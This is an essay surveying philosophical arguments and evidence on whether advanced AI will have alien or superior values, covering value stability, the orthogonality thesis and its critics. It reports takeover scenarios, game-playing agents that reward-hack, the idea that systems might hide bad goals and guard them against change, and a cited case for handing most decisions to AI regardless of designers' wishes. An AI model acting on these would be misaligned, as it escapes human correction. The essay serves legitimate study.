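# Alien or Superior Values in Advanced AI: The Arguments, and the Evidence on Whether Learned Values Are Stable

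## The claims, and what it means for a machine to have values

The values of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the priorities that guide its choices when it cannot satisfy every consideration at once. Some writers expect advanced AI to have values foreign to ours, pursuing ends that no human culture has cared for and giving little or no weight to what people care about. Others expect its values to be better than ours, because developers can shape a machine's character with morality in view, whereas human character came from evolution, which has no moral aim. Both groups assume that AI systems have values at all, in the sense of priorities that last from one situation to the next, but they argue less for that assumption than for their predictions.

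Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the "alien" view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research group Forethought who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, holds the "superior" view.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarizes the alien view. On this view, today's training methods will leave an AI with "a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives/heuristics" that happened to earn reward. Those drives will lead to catastrophe once the AI grows more powerful or meets inputs unlike those in its training. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

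On the other side, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) writes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems "are already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people" and concludes that they should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. But Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that current systems lack "consistent and stable preferences across time", and makes coherence a condition of handing anything over. If present models have no stable preferences, "nicer" can describe their replies, but not yet a character that will stay the same in a different job. So the argument is largely a forecast about later systems. Yudkowsky and Soares are also forecasting, since their argument doesn't require today's models to have settled drives, only that a later and more powerful system will steadily pursue something.

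### How a language model gets its dispositions

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two phases in training these models. In the first, developers feed the network the opening of a text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the network is very good at continuing any kind of text, such as a physics lecture or a scammer's letter, but nothing in this phase directly favours truth over plausibility.

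The second phase is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers may train the model to predict the good replies in sample conversations. They may also have people or other AI systems rate its replies, then adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. Some developers, including Anthropic, write principles for the model's character in a document they call a constitution and use it to produce training examples or grade replies.

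Each of these methods shifts the same weights so that some outputs become more likely than others. None of them installs a rule that the network must apply before it answers, and whatever values the model has are a product of those shifts. The text the model is given also matters. Goldstein and Levinstein note that prediction training, fine-tuning, the operator's instructions and the user's instructions all shape what an AI agent does, with no clear hierarchy of goals among them.

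### Four things called "values"

Suppose a company wants its assistant to be honest. Raters read pairs of replies and pick the one that looks more truthful, and fine-tuning makes such replies more likely. People may then say the model "values honesty", and they could mean any of four things.

*What training rewarded* is a fact about the company's procedure. Here the procedure rewarded replies that raters judged truthful, and their judgments matched the truth only where they could check it. Raters who couldn't check an obscure tax rule would have given a confident false answer about it the highest rating.

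The *learned objective* is what the trained network actually pursues. That objective might be to tell the truth, to say what a rater would believe, or to sound candid. The network may also have no single objective, only a loose collection of habits. If the raters never noticed the difference, their ratings fit all of these possibilities equally well.

*Stated values* are a model's statements about what it values or would choose. An example is answering "no" when asked whether it would mislead a customer to close a sale. A model can learn to give that answer from text, much as it learns to name the capital of France.

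A model's *enacted values* are the values that fit its behaviour in a task. One test is to give the model a spreadsheet that shows a missed sales target, ask it for a quarterly report, and see whether the draft mentions the miss.

The last of these is hard to measure. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study of training models towards chosen values, prompts a model to read a conversation and list the values that the assistant expresses, focusing on choices the assistant makes "where it has discretion". This restriction is sensible because a disclosure that the user demanded reveals little about the model's own priorities. But a reply can express empathy or candour when nothing is at stake, so these labels fall somewhere between stated and enacted values.

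Much of the alien argument depends on the gap between enacted values and the learned objective. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns against inferring that an AI is 95 percent nice because it acts nicely 95 percent of the time, since many different motives could produce that record. In the example, 95 honest reports out of 100 audited ones would fit an objective of satisfying auditors. The point is sound, but it doesn't support any particular hidden motive, because the five bad reports might come from a foreign objective, from misreading the spreadsheet or from chance.

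### When a value is worth attributing

Jared Moore, a computer scientist who has tested models for consistency, said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that calling a person biased means "they're going to act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances". The same holds for calling a model honest. Either description is justified when it lets an observer predict choices in situations other than the ones that prompted it.

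The strongest evidence that a model values honesty comes from cases where the honest reply means giving up something else its behaviour otherwise favours, such as a finished task or the user's approval. Mentioning the missed target to a manager who has just said that the report must look good is stronger evidence than mentioning it to a manager who asked about it. If a model does so, and also admits an error that costs its operator a refund and reports that its own code fails the tests, an observer has decent grounds for saying that it values honesty.

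The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. Someone taking the design stance assumes it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and over a wide range really does have beliefs and desires.

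Dennett saw that this might count too many things as having beliefs and desires. We can "predict" a lectern's behaviour by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this supposition adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model, because we can always find some value that matches a transcript we have already read.

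Treating the thermostat as wanting a warmer room is less silly and works a little, but its few "beliefs" would fit just as well if someone wired it to a water tank or a train's speed control. Dennett argues that the possible interpretations narrow only as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting. Similarly, if researchers watch the honest model only in chats with raters, "it values honesty" and "it values approval" predict the same replies, and only a wider range of tasks can separate them.

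Dennett also holds that when a person seems to have contradictory beliefs or to practise self-deception, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what that person believes or wants. By the same reasoning, if a model's choices are too unstable to support any single interpretation, the model has no determinate values on that point, not even hidden ones.

#### The objection that prediction is not enough

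In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next sentence. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

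Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to values. If the programmers had listed only truthful conversations, the machine would always be truthful, but the honesty would belong to the programmers. Philosophers still dispute the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, counts against it.

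Language models are not lookup tables of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and the model played equally well after an opening they had left out of its training. This is good evidence that models build internal representations, but it does not show that they want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein also think the case for representations is strong, and they leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act.

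Block's objection matters even to someone who cares only about prediction. Dennett's test covers everything a system would do, but researchers see only a sample of that behavior. Two internal processes that give the same results on every audited report can still give different results on the first unaudited one.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such attributions. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) treats them as harmless shorthand, like saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", but accepts that some systems could deserve the description. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider cases where a model uses a name to refer to something new. They argue that, on a view like Dennett's, these cases are evidence that models really have beliefs, desires and intentions, because attributing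 them explains the behaviour more easily than implementation details do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that language agents could have desires under a wide range of theories, including some that consider inner states.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that these are defined the way interpretation-based theories define beliefs and desires, but without the claim that they are real beliefs and desires. Quasi-desires are enough for judging the predictions that advanced AI will have alien or superior values, because a powerful system that acted just as if it wanted something terrible would do the same damage as one that really wanted it.

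Instability is a more serious difficulty, and Goldstein and Levinstein call it potentially the gravest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the prompt can alter a model's behaviour a good deal, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving one goal. They sketch two replies:

- Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Chalmers likewise ties the entity that people talk to to the memory of a particular conversation.
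- A steady goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie beneath the varied outputs.

Both replies allow that a model has desires, but they make claims about its lasting values harder to support. If every conversation brings a new agent, honesty in one does not guarantee honesty in the next. A model whose steady goal is to please would be honest only as long as honesty served that goal.

### What value stability is

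A system has value stability if it keeps the same priorities when the context changes but the morally relevant facts do not. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes stability a condition of having values, which it defines as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows in a model's judgments across diverse contexts.

A system's priority between two options, A and B, is stable over a set of contexts if the system favours the same option in every context when the morally relevant facts, F, are held fixed. A context, c, consists of the wording, language, role and task. A stricter standard requires p(A | F, c), the probability that the system chooses A, to be the same in every context, within sampling error. Under either standard, stability is always relative to the contexts that someone has tried.

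Three kinds of variation look alike in a transcript, and only one of them is instability.

**Random variation** is variation in a model's answers when the facts and context stay the same. The software usually draws each token by chance from the model's probabilities, so identical requests can get different answers. If the honest model mentions the missed target in 90 of 100 identical runs, p is about 0.9, and the ten omissions are random departures from a clear priority, though any one of them could still mislead a reader. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times per question at a low randomness setting. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions in an emoji prediction task, but stayed steady on mathematics. Choosing an emoji involves no moral priority, so the result shows how much subjective judgments can vary but provides little evidence about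 values.

**A systematic shift** occurs when the probability of a behavior changes with the context even though the facts stay the same. Suppose the user asks for a letter to shareholders instead of a report to shareholders. The same people will rely on the same figures, yet the missed target now appears in only 30 of 100 drafts. Averaging over more runs will not remove this difference, and it is instability in the full sense.

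Zhang and colleagues looked for shifts by placing descriptions of a situation before survey questions about ten basic human values. Prompts about social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten, and prompts about hierarchy shifted six, while benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all) hardly changed. Some of these shifts may not be faults, because a described situation can add new facts. For example, a person whose community is in danger has some reason to rank security higher.

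**One fixed value can call for different acts** when the facts change. If a novelist asks for the misleading report that a crooked executive in a story would write, the model can leave out the missed target every time and still be honest, because no reader will take the report for a real one. The act also depends on what the system believes. Block recalls an older argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for it only if they know that it is one. Similarly, a model that never saw the spreadsheet can repeat the wrong sales figure without being dishonest.

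Telling a systematic shift from a proper response therefore requires a moral judgment about which facts are morally relevant. A researcher who expects a model to give the same answer in a news article as in private advice has assumed that journalism brings no special duty of neutrality. A similar problem arises when a model changes its answer after hearing an argument. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems whose desires "only change in response to good reasons", a standard that allows a model to reverse itself after a sound objection but not after flattery. An experiment that records only whether the answer changed cannot distinguish these cases.

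## Whether high intelligence can go with any goal

Some people expect AI to have superior values simply because it will be more intelligent. They suppose that a mind that reasons far better than ours about physics will also reason far better about ethics, and will act accordingly. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption behind the growing use of AI in consequential work. If this is true, the alien view is wrong, and developers need only make their systems intelligent enough to have superior values. The opposing claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

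### What the thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end.

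The standard example is a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human in nearly every field, whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would use its understanding of metallurgy, economics and human psychology to make paperclips, out of human bodies if necessary. It would do this because it has no other final goal, not because it is stupid or malicious.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a glass holds water will drink it only if they want water. Better reasoning can correct the belief or find a quicker way to get water, but on Hume's view it cannot establish what people should ultimately want. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) summarizes their view that some things are worth wanting and others are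 not, so the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if Hume is wrong and moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. It might also be possible to build a powerful planning system with nothing like human beliefs and desires.

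Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He excluded such goals and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

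Much of the argument is about what would follow if no highly intelligent agent could have some goal, G. A human society that badly wanted to build a highly intelligent agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. Neither rewards nor evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a rich and determined society that itself pursued G would fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

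Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to an AI of human ability that has goal G. The weaker AI would ask what each option would lead to and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an Oracle. A critic might reply that an Oracle wise enough to give such advice would also be wise enough to refuse. That reply assumes the point in dispute unless the critic can explain why a system can't predict what a plan will do without also caring about the result.

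### Possible, buildable, likely

Armstrong thinks there is a strong case that highly intelligent minds with any goal could exist. He says his arguments make it more likely, but don't prove, that humans could build them. One argument is that human goals range from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, and we could give any goal a person has ever had to an AI of human ability. People also work hard at things they would never choose for themselves, for a salary or at gunpoint, and a designer could copy this in a machine by having one part reward or punish the rest.

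We can't infer from either claim which goals AI systems will probably have. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first advanced systems with particular goals in mind, so he thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on a system's intelligence to give it the goals they want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis just as modestly, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

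*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers who defend the claim that high intelligence can go with any goal and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair. A skilled locksmith can become a burglar, but to estimate how many do, we would need to know who becomes a locksmith and why. Similarly, to estimate how likely hostile AI is, we would need to know how training forms goals.

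*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that intelligence and values evolved together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is never neutral. This is an argument about likelihood, and even there it supports less than it seems to, because values that evolved with intelligence need not favour others. A leopard's intelligence, for example, is also full of values, but they don't include concern for the antelope it hunts.

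### The argument from intelligence to morality

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes the opposing case in a few lines. If some things are objectively worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent being would realise it, and if it were really rational it would start pursuing them. The post gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 percent. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that a genuine moral agent would adopt the objectively right values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

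1. A superintelligence reasons better than humans about everything.
2. Moral reasoning is part of reasoning.
3. There are moral truths, and good enough reasoning finds them.
4. Knowing that an act is right brings a motive to do it.
5. That motive outweighs whatever else the superintelligence wants.

If all five are true, a superintelligence would act well.

#### Better reasoning, including moral reasoning

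A superintelligence is by definition better than humans in virtually every field, which suggests that it would also be better at ethics. Leonard Dung, a philosopher who defends the orthogonality thesis, allows in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that such a system might answer moral questions better than anyone and write excellent ethics papers. But the machines that people worry about may not fit this definition. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better at only a few strategically important things, which need not include ethics.

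Both sides also appeal to history. In a short summary of the paper, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists who did evil, including the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Both are weak evidence. Many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and had strong reasons to leave regardless of their moral insight, and a few evil scientists don't show how scientists behave on average. All of these people also had a human upbringing and human needs, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of AI.

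#### Finding the moral truth

The claim that good reasoning finds moral truths assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If realism is false, a superintelligence could still make its values more consistent and better informed, but there would be no independent moral truths for it to find. Realism is widely held but far from settled. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 percent towards its denial.

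The moral truth might also be bad for us, so a superintelligence that acted morally would not necessarily be safe. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose it is objectively true that only pleasure and suffering matter. It would then be best to turn as much of the universe as possible into the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would dismantle us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

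#### From knowing to caring

The step from knowledge to motive relies on motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that a person can make this judgement without being motivated at all. In the same survey, 41 percent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 percent externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer philosophers will hold both views the argument needs, realism and internalism, than one would expect from the separate figures.

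The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who knows what is right and doesn't care. An example would be a professor of ethics who gives good advice and wins arguments about what people owe each other, but has no motivation to act accordingly. Externalists accept that such a person is possible. Internalists answer that the professor only uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, and so isn't making a moral judgment.

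Dung points out that this answer won't protect anyone. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong, explained why better than any philosopher and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could accept this and say only that the machine had never made a sincere moral judgement.

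That reply succeeds because the argument uses "knowing" in two senses. If knowing the moral truth means being able to give the right answers with the right reasons, intelligence may well be enough for it, but then the amoralist has this knowledge too. If knowing also requires being motivated by that truth, no amoralist has it, but we no longer have a reason to think that intelligence alone brings such knowledge. Bostrom makes the related point that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

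The motive would also have to outweigh the agent's other desires. Many internalists say only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can override this motivation. Plenty of people believe they ought to give more to charity and feel slightly motivated to do it, but spend the money on themselves.

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three conditions that together would force a superintelligence to act on objective morality. Moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and a form of internalism must hold that is strong enough for knowing them to compel action. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but would not put the probability at zero.

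### Whether some goals are too irrational to keep

A critic of the thesis might appeal to rationality instead of morality and argue that wanting to turn the world into paperclips is irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday, although once Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs. Bostrom takes no position on that and replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is the ability that would make a machine powerful.

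Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could plan well. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to guard their final goals against change, because a future self with different goals won't pursue the present ones. Hortense's goals seem to change twice a week, so Petersen argues that she is a bad planner by Bostrom's standard.

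This is a good objection to Hortense, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is the same every day. Petersen accepts that consistency is not enough for morality and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a fully coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

### Whether a superintelligence would question its goal

Humans can at least ask whether their goals are worth having. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a superintelligence should be able to do the same. They also argue that the usual case for AI as a threat to human existence uses "intelligence" in two senses, which obscures this point. The first premise of that case is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

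Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read charitably. But the claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, to a greater degree, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, and act on the revised goals. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the system becomes dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to consider things outside the game that also affect its chances of winning,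 such as its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask what would stop a machine that can reason like the general from also questioning whether winning matters. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

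Häggström replies that the program can consider both thoughts but has no reason to accept that some things are more important than winning at Go. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program measures importance by its only goal, nothing is more important than winning at Go, and it is right to reject the claim that something is. It would be wrong only if importance had an objective meaning, and even then it would need a reason to care, which brings back the Tall Order.

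The same reasoning explains why a superintelligence might examine its goal and keep it. Suppose someone asks the paperclip maximiser whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Dung compares this to a footballer who wants their team to win. Losing that desire would be bad for the team, since the player might join the other side.

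An agent can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that meets a stronger AI. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because the change will lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to separate two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, whereas on the weak version, nearly any combination is possible in some environment. The cases count only against the strong version. They also don't support the hope that an AI will improve morally, because the agent changes its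 goal under pressure and not because it has learned that the goal was bad.

Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the critics dispute. Humans are a difficult case for the defence, since they do seem to change what they want most. Dung offers two answers. The first is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. The second is that humans may revise their final goals while AI systems, being very different from humans, won't. The first answer is strained, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second may be right, but showing that would require evidence about machines.

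According to Goldstein and Levinstein, present language models have no clear hierarchy of goals. In this respect, the models are more like people than like the paperclip maximiser. A system without a single overriding goal has no fixed standard for rejecting a new goal, so reflection could change its values, possibly for the worse.

### Whether learning brings morality with it

Petersen also argues from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at a touch. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so a system with any but the simplest goal has to learn what its goal is. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn values as complex as ours.

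But learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the system uses seems to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and proposes coherence as the standard, because it is too formal to count as a goal itself. The system would adjust its beliefs and possible goals until they supported one another. A paperclip maximiser that reasoned this way would consider why its designers wanted paperclips. It would conclude that they wanted useful ones, and paperclips are useful only if there are people with paper to clip.

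Petersen then extends the argument from the designers to everyone else. Software can copy and split itself, so the machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its project. It should likewise see its designers as earlier participants in the project, with goals that bear on its own. It will also find no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, so it will end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen suggests that this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

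Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 percent, and grants that the argument fails if a very simple goal could drive a superintelligence. The weakest step seems to be the move from considering what the designers want to considering what everyone else wants. An AI could work out what its designers meant without giving weight to other people's interests, just as an executor can work out what a dead person meant by a clause in a will without giving the neighbours a share.

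The argument also assumes that learning a goal is a kind of reasoning about it, but gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights whether or not the model reasons about which goals to have.

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), suggests that responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, removing the ethical ability from a highly intelligent system would damage its other abilities.

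Railton's evidence comes mostly from child development. Infants have to trust their senses before they can check them, and trust other people before they know who is reliable. To predict what others will do, they learn to represent situations from other points of view, which ethical judgement also requires. In their second year, they will help a stranger finish a failed task without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from people in authority. Brain imaging is consistent with this, since moral judgement relies on a network that is also used for memory, imagining the future and working out what others think. Psychopaths, by contrast, tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge bad outcomes, even for themselves.

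Railton acknowledges the difficulty that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and successful, but replies that exploiting a community of knowledge is different from building one. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than if each car kept its data to itself for advantage.

This is good evidence that humans learn to understand people and cooperate with them as part of becoming intelligent, but weaker evidence that they learn to care about them. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purposes. Railton, too, requires an ethical system to give weight to other people's goals for their own sake, and a con artist can understand a victim's goals in detail without doing that. A language model also learns from text that human cooperation has already produced,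 so unlike a toddler, it doesn't have to earn anyone's trust first.

Railton's argument, if correct, would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely, but Railton doesn't claim that one is impossible. Dung therefore considers the argument compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, but not with its spirit. Dung argues that to undermine the thesis itself, critics would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

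Dung sees some reason to expect the opposite from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Developers choose the reward function, the rule that scores the results, and they can train a system to score very well under almost any such rule. Systems trained to play video games have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. If the reward function determines a system's final goals, those goals vary independently of its skill, much as Bostrom said. Developers of commercial language models also use reinforcement learning.

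Dung acknowledges that training can fail if rewards come too rarely, and that nobody knows whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The argument may also not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Dung also uses "goal" in a thin sense, to mean a pattern in behaviour, but the objective a system learns can differ from what training rewarded. This difference makes the parallel with Bostrom less exact, but it doesn't help the critics, because a system that fails to learn the intended goal is not especially likely to learn a moral one instead. A more serious problem is that language models get much of their general knowledge from predicting human text, before anyone rewards their replies. A program that learns a single game by collecting points is therefore weak evidence about whether such broad ability can come with any goal.

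### What the debate leaves to evidence

These arguments establish that good values don't follow from high intelligence alone. They leave open what values training will produce and what will happen to those values once a system starts to reflect on them. Häggström, crediting Armstrong with the idea, pictures an AI's final goal as a point that may move as the AI revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, the only resting place is the goal that morality prescribes. There may instead be a modest number of resting places, in which case designers would have to start a system near a good one. The goal may also never settle.

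Experiments can help distinguish these possibilities, but a system's understanding is easier to test than its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work finding that language models have a consistently high level of moral understanding, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. A superintelligence therefore need not interpret its instructions as crudely as the paperclip maximiser does. But the same paper warns that bad goals may be hard to detect, because researchers still struggle to interpret even current systems and because a system with such goals might have reason to hide them. An amoralist would do well on a written ethics exam, so researchers also need to see what a system does when acting on its answers would mean giving something up.

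## What would make a machine's values alien

Intelligence alone doesn't determine an AI's goals, so arguments that its values will be alien must depend on how developers build it. People who make these arguments use "alien" in at least three senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three senses of "alien"

Most plainly, an agent's values can be alien in content, meaning that it cares about things we don't. Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that is passionate about making pebble heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a size correct, and they quarrel over the large ones. A reader soon notices that the correct sizes are prime numbers, which can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. A heap of 91 might look correct, but it isn't, because 91 is 7 times 13. These values are foreign to us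 but easy to understand, and the reader can state them more exactly than the pebble-sorters can.

An agent's values could also be unfamiliar in their structure. It could care about familiar things, such as honesty, approval and finishing the job, but have no single set of priorities among them, so the wording of a request might decide which one it acts on. Carlsmith warns in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a tangle of habits and heuristics isn't enough to make a mind alien, because human behaviour comes from one too. We would have to show that the behaviour as a whole follows a pattern unlike ours. Many people are less generous when they are in a hurry, for example, but few would reverse their view of assisted dying because a question said "oppose" instead of "approve".

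In the third sense, a machine's values are alien if we could not understand them, or what they lead to, even if someone explained them patiently. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this with imaginary memoirs by humans whose values were set by ants. In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and take deep satisfaction in spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans carry on as before, because they learned only tasks that ants can conceive of and never studied disease.

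The humans in the second memoir have more freedom. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them beside the colonies and enjoy killing them, though some of the anteaters eat ants first. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans, but they could not grasp the idea of an anteater farm. In a later memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them travelling at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want here, since an ant that could understand the offer would be a different kind of creature.

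We understand the farmers' motive, but the ants can't understand where it leads once the farmers can do things no ant has imagined. So a machine could start with a value that we understand, and even approve of, and still produce results that we couldn't judge.

This worry applies only if AI becomes as far superior to us as we are to ants. Conitzer considers the alternative that humans, with effort and some help, could learn to understand anything a machine could. He is sceptical, partly because quantum physics is still unintuitive to us after a century. But the example also supports the alternative, because physicists who can't picture quantum mechanics still teach it and build devices with it, while no ant does anything comparable with human farming.

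### From many possible goals to alien ones

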